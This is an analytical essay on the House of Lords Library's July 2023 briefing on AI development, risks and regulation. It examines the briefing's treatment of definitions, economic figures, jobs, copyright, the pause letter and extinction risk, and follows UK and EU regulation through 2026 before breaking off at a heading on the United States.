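# The House of Lords Library briefing "Artificial intelligence: Development, risks and regulation" (July 2023)

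## What is the briefing, and how does it explain AI to peers?

*Artificial intelligence: Development, risks and regulation* is a briefing paper for members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. James Tobin (2023) wrote it for the Lords Library, which published it on 18 July 2023, six days before peers were to debate the subject. The 35-page paper covers what AI is, the benefits and harms people expect from it, and how the UK, the EU and the US proposed to regulate it.

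Lord Ravensdale moved the motion for the debate, that the House "takes note of the ongoing development of advanced artificial intelligence", along with its risks and possible ways to regulate it in the UK and internationally. He is an engineer at the design company Atkins and a crossbencher, a peer who belongs to no political party. According to Hansard (2023), the official record of proceedings, he told the chamber that it was "not just my debate", since several other crossbenchers, including Baroness Kidron, had proposed the same topic.

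A motion to take note lets the Lords discuss a subject without deciding anything about it. According to the UK Parliament's glossary entry *Motion to take note*, the mover must word the motion neutrally, though speakers may give any opinion they like. Peers therefore could not use the debate to change the law or bind ministers. They could use their experience to "draw the government's attention to concerns", as the UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) puts it, and a minister had to reply. Peers needed the briefing to prepare what they would say rather than to decide how to vote.

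### The Lords Library and its briefings

The Library opened in 1826 as a collection of law books, and for more than a century it mainly served the judicial work of the House. It got a proper research service only after a committee under Lord Eccles recommended one in 1977. *Behind the scenes at the House of Lords Library* (Purvis, 2017) describes the people who write the briefings as generalists who sift large volumes of evidence and work to strict deadlines. Purvis, then the Library's head of research, wrote that these deadlines made them rely increasingly on blogs and university contacts. MPs have a separate research service in the House of Commons Library.

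Patrick Vollmer, the Lords librarian, introduced briefings ahead of debates after becoming head of research in 2013. Until then, researchers had mostly answered individual enquiries, he said in *An open book*, a PoliticsHome interview apparently from shortly before the summer of 2023. The House of Lords Library now publishes a briefing on every major item of business, giving members an overview of the topic, its progress in Parliament and recent developments. The briefings are written for peers and their staff, who may discuss them with the author. The public can only read them online. Vollmer said the briefings had received 850,000 hits in the last full year.

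The House of Lords Library states that its briefings provide "impartial, authoritative, politically balanced information" in support of members' parliamentary duties. It adds that briefings are general, are no substitute for specific advice, and aim to be correct on the day of publication. Staff do not necessarily update them afterwards. The online version of Tobin's paper, for example, still describes the debate of 24 July 2023 as upcoming.

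The briefing belongs to a series called "In Focus", which the UK Parliament's *Lords In Focus* defines as "concise briefings" on bills, debates or other issues of interest to members. In 2026 the House of Lords Library used the series for topics as different as skills policy after the age of 16 and the plans of Andy Burnham's new government. Tobin's briefing is 35 pages, which is somewhat long for a briefing described as concise.

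The timing explains some of that length. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) later said that the consumer tools of that winter "radically shifted public conversation" about AI. The government's consultation on its March 2023 white paper, which set out its plans for regulating AI, had closed on 21 June, and ministers had not yet published an analysis of the replies. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a global summit on AI safety for the autumn. The Lords had also begun collecting evidence for an inquiry into large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as Computer Weekly's *House of Lords launches an investigation into generative AI* reported.

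### The five parts

Tobin's order roughly follows the motion's: development first, then risks, then regulation at home and abroad.

Part 1 covers what artificial intelligence is and takes up about 12% of the text. Part 2, on benefits and risks, is the longest at about 28%. It opens with figures on the UK's AI companies, lists possible benefits and dangers, discusses jobs, and ends with a case study of the creative industries, where the main dispute was over the use of copyrighted work to train AI systems.

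Part 3, about 16% of the briefing, covers calls for governments to adapt quickly. It draws mostly on two 2023 documents: an open letter asking for a pause in the development of the largest AI systems, and a joint report by the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague. Tobin says here that he concentrated on publications since the start of 2023 because the field was moving fast, and he refers readers to a May 2022 Library briefing for the earlier history.

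Part 4 (about 23% of the briefing) covers the UK's approach, including existing law, the white paper, and guidance for civil servants, schools and universities. Part 5 (about 20%) describes the EU and US approaches and ends with lessons for the UK, all taken from the Blair-Hague report.

By these shares, parts 4 and 5 devote more than two-fifths of the briefing to regulation, over three times the space given to explaining the technology. That is a sensible split for legislators, but it makes the 12% in part 1 especially important, because a peer without a technical background would learn the vocabulary for the rest of the briefing there.

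### How Tobin defines AI

Tobin begins by admitting that nobody has agreed on a single definition. In broad terms he takes AI to mean computer systems that can do work "normally requiring human intelligence", together with the theory behind them. Recognising speech, making decisions and translating are among his examples. He then takes a list of current uses from IBM:

- extracting information from pictures
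- transcribing or understanding speech
- finding patterns and insights in written text
- reading text aloud
- moving autonomously through a space
- looking for patterns in large amounts of data

The last item is machine learning, which is a technique behind most of the others more than a use in its own right.

The briefing then gives familiar examples of AI in use. Banks use it to flag suspicious activity, such as odd debit card payments or large deposits. The NHS uses it to help radiologists assess X-rays, to help clinicians read brain scans faster, and to support patients in "virtual wards" at home who would otherwise be in hospital. Tobin also briefly explains how AI works. A system finds patterns and correlations in a large dataset, uses them to build or adjust an algorithm, and applies that algorithm to new data to predict what will happen. The data may be structured, like a record of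 bank transactions, or unstructured, like data on a driverless car's surroundings.

For the main terms Tobin relies on the House of Commons Library, which had in turn drawn on Stanford University and other sources. There are four entries:

- Narrow AI performs one specific task, such as speech recognition, using specific datasets, and cannot adapt to another task.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or "strong" AI, can undertake any intellectual task that a human can. Tobin notes that no system had achieved this. He adds a test from the computer scientist Nils John Nilsson: whether a system could learn the jobs that people ordinarily do, from library assistant to roofer.
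- Machine learning is a method that can achieve narrow AI. The system learns from examples, without a programmer writing out every instruction, and amends its algorithm according to how accurate its predictions prove.
- Deep learning is a type of machine learning whose design borrows from the structure of the human brain.

The briefing covers foundation models under deep learning. Developers train these models on very large, unlabelled datasets, and people can then adapt them to many tasks they were not explicitly trained for. Large language models are one example. Developers sometimes "fine-tune" such a model by training it further on additional data for a particular goal, which is how ChatGPT came to answer questions and requests in human-like text.

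Each entry is adequate on its own, but together they don't make clear how to classify ChatGPT. The briefing describes foundation models as a product of deep learning, deep learning as a type of machine learning, and machine learning as a method for achieving narrow AI. Yet it defines narrow AI as unable to adapt to another task, which is the ability that distinguishes foundation models. The entries don't strictly contradict each other, since Tobin writes only that machine learning "can be used" for narrow AI. ChatGPT did not meet the definition of AGI either, so part 1 gave peers no term for how general the systems between narrow AI and AGI were, though these had prompted most of the public argument. The briefing also doesn't define "advanced artificial intelligence", the phrase in the motion.

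### The ChatGPT box

ChatGPT wrote about a third of part 1. Under the label "Text generated directly by AI", Tobin prints its answer to a request to define the key forms of AI, and offers it "as a basis for comparison" with the definitions above it. Four of the six entries (narrow AI, general AI, machine learning and deep learning) match the Commons Library's. The other two are natural language processing (getting computers to interpret and produce human language) and robotics. ChatGPT's list therefore mixes categories based on how general a system is, how developers build it and what people use it for. Like the Commons Library, ChatGPT described general AI as something that did not yet exist.

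The box probably worked well as a demonstration. Many peers may not have used a chatbot by July 2023, and the briefing showed them a page of ChatGPT's prose, fluent and mostly sound, next to a human-written version of the same thing. One speaker in the debate later reused the text. The box is weaker as evidence, because Tobin does not give the exact prompt, the date or the version of ChatGPT, and he does not go through the answer for errors. Readers could check four of the six entries against the Commons Library's wording but would have to take the other two on trust.

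Tobin then warns, in one sentence, that large language models such as ChatGPT and Google Bard have sometimes been prone to "hallucinating" inaccurate information, which they give to the user as an answer. He does not explain why this happens, and his description of ChatGPT a few lines earlier makes it harder to guess. He calls it a system that uses "a wide knowledge base" to respond to prompts, which sounds like something that looks up facts. A language model by itself generates likely text from patterns in its training data, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. In PoliticsHome, Vollmer described a colleague who asked a chatbot who the Lords librarian was and got the name of a former member of staff who had never had anything to do with the library.

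### The size of the UK's AI sector

After the definitions, Tobin turns to money. All five headline figures come from the *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study* (2023), which consultants prepared for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Tobin explains little about what the figures count, so the table adds explanations and the 2024 values from the study's later edition.

| Figure in the briefing | What it measures | 2024 |
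|---|---|---|
| 3,170 companies | Active UK firms that provide AI infrastructure, products or services | 5,862 |
| £10.6bn revenue | One year's income from AI activity alone, leaving out the firms' other business | £23.9bn |
| About 50,000 jobs | Full-time equivalent posts in AI-related roles at those firms | 86,139 |
| £3.7bn gross value added | Gross profit plus staff pay, amortisation and depreciation | £11.8bn |
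| £18.8bn private investment | The total that investors put into these firms since 2016 | No matching total |

The investment figure is a sum over several years and the revenue figure covers one, so they are not directly comparable. More importantly, the consultants left out companies that only use AI made by others. They would count a firm that sells a fraud detection system, but not a bank that buys it. The figures therefore describe the industry that makes AI and don't measure what AI was doing for the rest of the economy. Tobin mentions neither this exclusion nor the consultants' warning that their methods were experimental. Official statistics have no category for AI firms, so the consultants used language models to identify them from websites, news and other sources.

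Tobin introduces the figures as evidence that the sector was already making "a significant contribution to the UK economy". Whether it was significant depends on the comparison. £3.7bn is about 0.15% of the UK's 2021 GDP, which the consultancy McKinsey, quoted a few pages later, put at $3.1tn. The contribution was very uneven. In DSIT's breakdown, large firms made up 4% of firms but had 71% of the revenue and about £4.5bn of gross value added. Small and micro firms together had negative value added of more than £1bn, because many were still spending investors' money on staff before they had much to sell. Tobin reports the negative ratios for these firms and the reason for them.

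Since then, value added has roughly tripled in two years, though some of that growth may reflect changes in how companies are labelled. The UK government's analysts found that 165 large firms entered the count for 2024, partly because companies now mention AI more often when they describe their products. Firms for which AI is only one line of business accounted for 96% of that year's rise in revenue.

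## Which risks did it set out, and how did it treat the risk of human extinction?

After the sector figures, Tobin lists AI's possible benefits and its risks, both taken from other writers. The benefits come from a European Parliament web article, *Artificial intelligence: threats and opportunities*, published in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. They include better health care, safer cars, cheaper public services and safer workplaces, where robots could take over dangerous tasks. The Parliament also expected AI to strengthen democracy by preventing disinformation, and to help the authorities predict crimes and assess which prisoners might flee.

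Some of these are benefits only from a certain point of view. The list of benefits includes using AI for hacking and phishing in cyberwarfare, although AI-driven weapons are listed as a risk a few lines later. It also includes crime prediction, to which the listed risks of bias and privacy directly apply. Tobin doesn't comment on the overlap. The Parliament's article also had a section on threats, which described using AI too little as a major threat. From that section, Tobin names only liability, the question of who is responsible when AI causes harm.

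For the other risks, Tobin used an article on the Forbes website by Bernard Marr, a futurist who writes about business and advises companies on technology. *The 15 Biggest Risks Of Artificial Intelligence* (Marr, 2023) described each risk in a few sentences, and Tobin shortened most of these descriptions to one line. The table groups the risks by subject and gives each one's place in the original order.

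| Subject | Risks |
|---|---|
| Systems that people cannot fully understand or direct | Lack of transparency (1), ethical concerns (4), unintended consequences (14) |
| Treatment of individuals | Bias and discrimination (2), privacy (3) |
| Hostile or reckless use | Security, including autonomous weapons (5), an arms race (11), misinformation (13) |
| Work, wealth and power | Concentration of power (6), job displacement (8), economic inequality (9) |
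| People's abilities and relationships | Dependence on AI (7), loss of human connection (12) |
| Law | Legal and regulatory challenges (10) |
| Humanity's future | Existential risks (15) |

Neither man estimates how likely each risk is or how much harm it would do, so a decline in social skills gets about as much space as human extinction. Tobin covers existential risk last, in one sentence. He writes that it includes the rise of artificial general intelligence that "surpasses human intelligence" and raises long-term risks for humanity's future. He does not say why greater intelligence would be dangerous, though Marr had given a brief reason, that such systems "may not be aligned with human values or priorities".

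Tobin probably dropped this reason to save space. He also shortened the entry on security, keeping autonomous weapons and cutting cyberattacks. But most readers can guess what goes wrong in a cyberattack or a privacy breach, while the entry on existential risk makes little sense without an explanation of how it could happen.

### Jobs

Tobin devotes a section to jobs, based on two studies that reach different conclusions. The government commissioned the first from the consultancy PwC in 2021. PwC estimated that about 7% of existing UK jobs could face a high probability (above 70%) of automation within five years, about 18% within ten and just under 30% within twenty. These figures are shares of jobs at risk, not forecasts of how many will disappear. PwC expected the largest job losses in manufacturing, further losses in transport, public administration and retail, and the largest gains in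 health and social work. Lower-paid clerical jobs were the most vulnerable, while managers and professionals stood to gain. PwC thought the most plausible assumption was that the long-run effect on employment would be broadly neutral.

In the second study, from March 2023, OpenAI researchers found that higher-paid occupations tended to be more exposed to large language models. Jobs that rely on programming and writing were more exposed, and jobs that rely on science and critical thinking were less exposed.

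Tobin reports the disagreement but does little to explain it. Much of it arises because the two studies measured different things. PwC considered automation in general, including robots and driverless vehicles, which is why factories and transport did badly. OpenAI looked only at language models, which are strongest at office work. "Exposed" also means something weaker than "at risk of automation", because OpenAI's researchers counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. A highly exposed programmer could simply get more done. The OpenAI study also used American occupations, so it was not a forecast for the UK.

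The remaining figures are optimistic ones about productivity. Deloitte thought AI could raise UK labour productivity by 25% by 2035. McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add $2.6tn to $4.4tn a year to the world economy. Tobin introduces this as value equal to the UK's GDP "over the coming years", which makes an annual figure sound like a total. Tobin names PwC, Deloitte, McKinsey and OpenAI as sources but doesn't mention that the first three advise companies on using AI and that OpenAI sells it.

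The first five years of PwC's forecast have now passed, and the UK evidence is mixed. *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026), a blog post by a Bank of England staff member, compared online job adverts across occupations. Adverts fell 15% in the third of occupations most exposed to AI, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed. Customer service fell 23% and administrative work 22%, which fits PwC's expectation about clerical jobs. But firms were also correcting for over-hiring after the pandemic, facing higher labour costs and adjusting to remote work, so Schlicht thinks it is too early to attribute the fall to AI with any confidence.

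But employment itself rose by 5% to 10% in AI-exposed occupations, depending on the measure of exposure, and fell by 2% to 4% in the least exposed ones, according to British Progress' *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* Both results can be true if employers are keeping their staff and recruiting fewer new ones, in which case young people would feel the effect first. PwC's emphasis has also changed. PwC UK's *2026 AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) describes the main signal as rapid change in the skills employers want, "rather than job losses".

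### Copyright and the creative industries

Copyright is the only case that Tobin works through in detail. Developers train generative models on very large collections of text, images and music, and this involves copying. Using software to find patterns in such collections is called text and data mining. UK copyright law has had an exception for mining since 2014, but only for non-commercial research, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023).

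In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office, the government agency for copyright and patents, decided to extend the copyright exception to cover data mining "for any purpose". This would have let AI companies train commercial products on copyrighted work without a licence. In January 2023 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the plan "misguided". It wanted the office to stop work on the change immediately, assess the effect on the creative industries and, if the assessment showed harm, look at alternatives such as the EU's. The government dropped the plan, citing new evidence, and promised a code of practice by the summer.

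Tobin refers readers to his section on the EU for the EU alternative, but that section is about the AI Act and does not explain the EU's rules on text and data mining, which let copyright owners opt out. He also quotes nobody who favoured the wider exception. After describing the government's retreat, he turns to a lawsuit by two authors against OpenAI and to the Creators' Rights Alliance, which wanted no mining without consent. However, the Library and Archives Copyright Alliance told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that dropping the exception would stop the UK from getting the full benefit of AI, including in research.

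The promised code never appeared because the two industries could not agree on one. A later government preferred an exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's, but abandoned that preference on 18 March 2026. The House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter to the minister for the creative industries, describes many creators' relief at this. The committee's chair, Caroline Dinenage, also complained that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take. On 13 October 2026 she was still asking which minister was responsible for the subject.

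Smaller questions are also open. In the petition *Protect creators' rights*, Edward Phelan asks for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a wider review. In 2025 the High Court rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that the AI company Stability AI had infringed its copyright in the UK. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. In *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the law firm Pinsent Masons says it does not expect a ruling to settle everything.

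Ministers have twice backed a copyright exception for AI training and then withdrawn it, so Tobin's example is still relevant. He explained the argument well enough for peers to follow it, though he mostly gave the creators' side.

### The pause letter and the reply from BCS

Peers reading the briefing would have met the idea of losing control of AI mainly through an open letter of March 2023, coordinated by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI policy. The signatories wanted a pause of at least six months in the creation of "giant" AI systems so that people could study the dangers. Tobin puts their number at more than 1,000, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. This was an early count, and the number had passed 20,000 by April, according to the institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), and 30,000 by September, according to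 its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

Tobin quotes the letter at length. Its signatories believed that AI companies were racing to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether humanity should develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace it, and whether it should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The questions are rhetorical, and the quoted text does not explain how the loss of control would happen.

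An explanation was close at hand. Tobin next cites *Policymaking in the Pause*, the institute's paper of recommendations for governments. In its introduction, the Future of Life Institute warned that advanced systems could pursue goals, whether people had set them or the systems had set their own, while placing almost no value on human safety or even human existence. A footnote gives a rough probability. In a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts, nearly half gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, on the scale of human extinction. Surveys like this are weak evidence, since nobody has a track record of predicting such events, but they do indicate that the worry was common among specialists. Tobin passed over both the mechanism and the number and listed the paper's seven recommendations:

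1. Require independent audits and certification of certain AI systems, including powerful general-purpose ones, before release.
2. Regulate access to computing power, so that developers must complete a risk assessment before they can use large amounts of it.
3. Set up capable national AI agencies.
4. Make developers liable for harm that their systems cause.
5. Prevent and track leaks of AI models.
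6. Spend more on technical research into AI safety.
7. Develop standards for identifying and managing AI-generated content and recommendations.

The briefing gives only the headings, so the details in the first two items come from the institute. None of the seven items requires a pause, and the institute offered them to governments whether or not the companies agreed to one.

Tobin also presents the opposing view of BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, which argued that a pause would be "asymmetrical". BCS said that no one could make every company, criminal group and country obey, so those who complied would fall behind and the least scrupulous developers would gain most. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the rewards for breaking an embargo would be very large.

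BCS was right that a pause would not work in practice. By 30 May 2023 the Future of Life Institute was already lamenting, in *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023), that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". This doesn't quite confirm the asymmetry argument, which depends on some developers stopping while others continue, because none of the leading developers stopped.

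Other parts of the BCS case were weaker, and Tobin left them out. In *Helping AI grow up without pressing 'pause'*, BCS members objected to pausing "all AI research and development" because they feared this would delay work on climate change and disease. The letter asked only for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Tobin never gives that threshold, so peers could not have judged how much research a pause would have affected.

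BCS also thought it "somewhat misleading" to suggest that "too powerful" AI would emerge within six months, or even six years. Later progress counts against that view. Singapore Law Watch's *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break* reports that Anthropic's May 2025 Claude model achieved a threefold speed-up when rewriting code to make AI programs run faster, and that its April 2026 model achieved a 52-fold speed-up. Anthropic revived the idea of a slowdown in June 2026. A commentary from the National University of Singapore criticised the company for setting no criteria for ending one.

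Tobin presents BCS as the answer to the letter, which makes the two sides look further apart than they were. Both wanted labelling and outside audits of AI systems. They differed over how much should be compulsory, and BCS had no equivalent of the proposal to control computing power. For peers considering legislation, these differences were more useful than the disagreement over a pause, which nobody was observing.

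### The missing extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It was probably the best-known statement on the subject that year, and Lord Fairfax read it out in the Lords debate.

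The briefing does not mention the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction risk. The word "extinction" appears nowhere in the text, and "existential" appears once, in the last of the 15 risks. Timing can't explain the omission, because the statement came out seven weeks before the briefing, which cites a government announcement from as late as 7 July. Bernard Marr's article, the source of the 15 risks, was published on 2 June, three days after the statement, but cites only the open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

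An interim report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee is a fair comparison because the MPs agreed it at almost the same time. The Commons ordered it to be printed on 19 July, the day after the Library published Tobin's paper, and it came out on 31 August. The committee listed twelve challenges for governing AI and, like Marr, put the existential one last. The MPs were not alarmist, and wrote elsewhere in the report that people should not view AI as "a form of magic" or as something that creates sentient machines.

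Even so, the briefing gave the twelfth challenge six paragraphs. Ian Hogarth, the head of the government's AI taskforce, had written that "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Two researchers described routes to catastrophe that did not require a superhuman machine, such as new biological weapons and the weakening of nuclear deterrence. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, thought the predictions could come true and suggested nuclear arms control as a model for preventing them. Joelle Pineau of Meta, by contrast, argued that a focus on artificial general intelligence crowds out every other discussion. The briefing mentioned the extinction statement only in passing, with a footnote that let readers find it.

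The MPs also quoted the government's March 2023 white paper, which called the existential risks from artificial general intelligence "high impact but low probability". Tobin describes the same white paper at length in part 4 of the briefing but leaves that judgement out. Had he included it, peers would have learned the government's official view of the gravest risk on his list.

Tobin's approach can reasonably be defended. The Library has to be impartial, and he attributed every claim and gave no verdict of his own. Library researchers also work to short deadlines, whereas the committee had been taking evidence since October 2022 and had heard from 24 people. Quoting the extinction statement would not have explained the risk, because the statement contains no argument. Some of its supporters were also uneasy about it. Two days after it appeared, Schneier (2023) wrote in *On the Catastrophic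 Risk of AI* that he still thought catastrophic risk worth worrying about but should "learn not to sign on to group statements". Tobin's silence on the statement did not favour one side, since he also does not mention a letter declaring that AI is "not an existential threat to humanity", for which BCS was collecting signatures from 7 June.

The case against the briefing's treatment of extinction is stronger than the case for it. The briefing cited a Lords committee, the government's response and a body representing creators on copyright, and a government-commissioned study and research by OpenAI on jobs. On extinction, it used one line from a business writer's list and left out the reason given there. It could have stayed impartial by treating extinction as it treated the proposed pause, reporting who was worried and who disagreed. Two sentences would have been enough to cover the statement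 on extinction and the white paper's description of the risk as "low probability". Without them, a peer who relied on the briefing could easily have taken extinction for a futurist's speculation, and would not have learned that the people building the most advanced systems had publicly signed the warning.

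## How did it present the choices for regulation, and what became of them?

The House of Lords Library briefing covers regulation more thoroughly than the risk of human extinction, and compares three systems. The UK planned to rely on its existing regulators, the EU was writing one law for every sector, and US federal agencies each dealt with AI in their own field.

### The UK's white paper

The UK plan came from the government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own sectors:

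- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable
- organisations should be suitably open about their AI and able to explain what it does
- AI should treat people fairly
- someone should be clearly responsible for each system
- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right

At first, no Act of Parliament would make the principles binding. Ministers feared that "rigid and onerous" legal requirements would hold back innovation. They expected to later require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but would drop the idea if the voluntary version worked. Even that duty would have been fairly weak, because a regulator would have had to consider the principles but could still have decided that something else mattered more.

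Tobin also reports the government's view that the Equality Act 2010 may cover discrimination by an AI system, product safety law covers some goods that contain AI, and consumer law covers some contracts. Ministers conceded that risks could fall into gaps between regulators. They did not know, for example, whether consumer law or tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) would protect someone harmed by an AI product. Many respondents to an earlier consultation wanted stronger central coordination. The government therefore promised central functions, such as monitoring risks across the economy and supporting trial schemes for new products, but no new AI regulator.

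This account is accurate but comes almost entirely from ministers. Even the criticisms are ones the government chose to report, and part 4 quotes nobody who thought the plan was too weak. The Conservatives kept the principles voluntary in their February 2024 response to the consultation. They lost office that July without having created the duty.

### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

Tobin reports that the government was dissolving the AI Council, an independent committee of advisers, and that a new Foundation Model Taskforce would replace it. But according to the official statement he quotes next, a "wider group of expert advisers" would take over the advisory role, and the taskforce would work alongside them.

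His description of the taskforce's budget is more misleading. He writes that the taskforce had received £100mn to develop a British model like ChatGPT for the health service and other users. When ministers announced the money in April 2023, they said it had the broader purpose of building national capability in foundation models and encouraging their safe use. Tobin also says that the taskforce would lead on the "adoption and regulation" of AI, and he quotes the government saying it would work on safety and research, so a peer could have come away with three different ideas of its job.

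The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the summit Tobin had mentioned as upcoming. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests models that other organisations build, and it has not built a British ChatGPT. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists and was evaluating new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

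The institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that a company will act when the institute thinks a model is less safe than the company does.

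The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which published the white paper, has also been broken up. In July 2026, peers were asking what this meant for AI funding and strategy, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026).

### The promised AI bill

Labour came to power in July 2024 and promised in that month's King's Speech to legislate on the developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for "frontier" AI, the most capable systems of the day.

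The committee listed ten gaps, including that the government has no legal power to obtain a model for testing, make companies report incidents, or stop a release, and that whistleblowers have too little protection. Among other remedies, the MPs suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) had called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. These demands go much further than the white paper, in which ministers contemplated at most a duty on regulators and no new duties for developers.

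Narayan announced the government's own measures on 12 October 2026. In two pilot schemes, officials had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments, and the government would now extend the work. Officials were also planning how to respond if AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, caused serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes his request to AI companies, which he had no power to enforce: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

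In the speech that accompanied the measures, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he compared the task to the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so Britain needed expert institutions as well as legislation. This is a good argument for the AI Security Institute, but the institute has no legal right comparable to the factory inspectors' right to enter the mills.

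Narayan told the same audience that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Days earlier, he had said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) because it lacks the necessary energy and data centres and because copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese's publication partner Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work generally risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban. A British copyright rule also doesn't stop people in Britain from using a model trained abroad.

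The nearest thing to frontier AI legislation is now a clause the government proposed on 19 October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as hospitals and energy. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest measure that would help ministers find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would consult industry and settle the details later in secondary legislation, the rules they make under powers in an Act.

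In a critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), Smith reads the same clause much more broadly. Smith argues that if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. The two accounts are compatible if the clause gives ministers wide powers that they intend to use narrowly. Much would then depend on the secondary legislation, which Parliament usually examines less closely than a bill. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November.

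On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a separate law to slow or regulate frontier AI. According to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026), he also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. He feared Britain would lose access to the best models, and said no country could pass such a law on its own. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

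Smith cites research on access to AI models by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. If the EU's AI law accounted for the whole difference between the UK and the EU, it would have affected about one release in 25, but other EU rules, such as those on privacy and competition, probably explain part of it. The loss of access is real, but far short of being cut off. Reynolds has a stronger case if he means that companies would find it easier to leave Britain because it is a much smaller market than the EU.

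### The EU's AI Act

Tobin describes the EU approach as "horizontal", meaning that one set of rules covers AI in all sectors. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with four levels of risk.

| Level of risk | An example from the briefing | What the proposal required |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by governments | A ban |
| High | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | Risk assessment, good data, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things |
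| Limited | Chatbots | Users must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | Spam filters | Nothing new |

The risk levels depend on what a system is for, which is a problem for a model like the one behind ChatGPT, because it can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. Tobin explains the resulting argument well, using a Politico article. In February 2023 the two MEPs leading on the bill, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed adding systems that write complex text without human oversight to the high-risk list. Axel Voss, a centre-right MEP, objected that this would catch many harmless activities. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute thought it covered too little, because other general-purpose systems were risky too.

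MEPs then wrote separate duties for developers of foundation models, who would have to assess and reduce risks and register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated and publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training.

Tobin's one clear mistake here is to call Benifei and Tudorache the Act's "original proposers". The Commission proposed it, as he correctly says about a page earlier, and they were steering it through the European Parliament. His account of the Parliament's amendments stops in May 2023, when they had passed only in committee. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, more than a month before the briefing came out.

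Tobin correctly forecast that the EU would agree the final text by late 2023 or early 2024. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024. It kept the four risk levels and most of the idea behind the foundation model duties, but called these models "general-purpose AI models". All developers of such models must publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

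The bans have applied since February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models, which MEPs added because of ChatGPT, since August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law, delayed them until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The high-risk list, which takes up more of Tobin's EU section than anything else, still has little practical force.

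The UK government had said in its white paper that the EU's "relatively fixed definition" of AI lacked detail and could hinder innovation. The delay to the EU's law somewhat supports the concern that a detailed law is hard to apply on time. It doesn't show that the UK's voluntary principles worked better, since the EU at least has binding rules for the most powerful models.

### The United States

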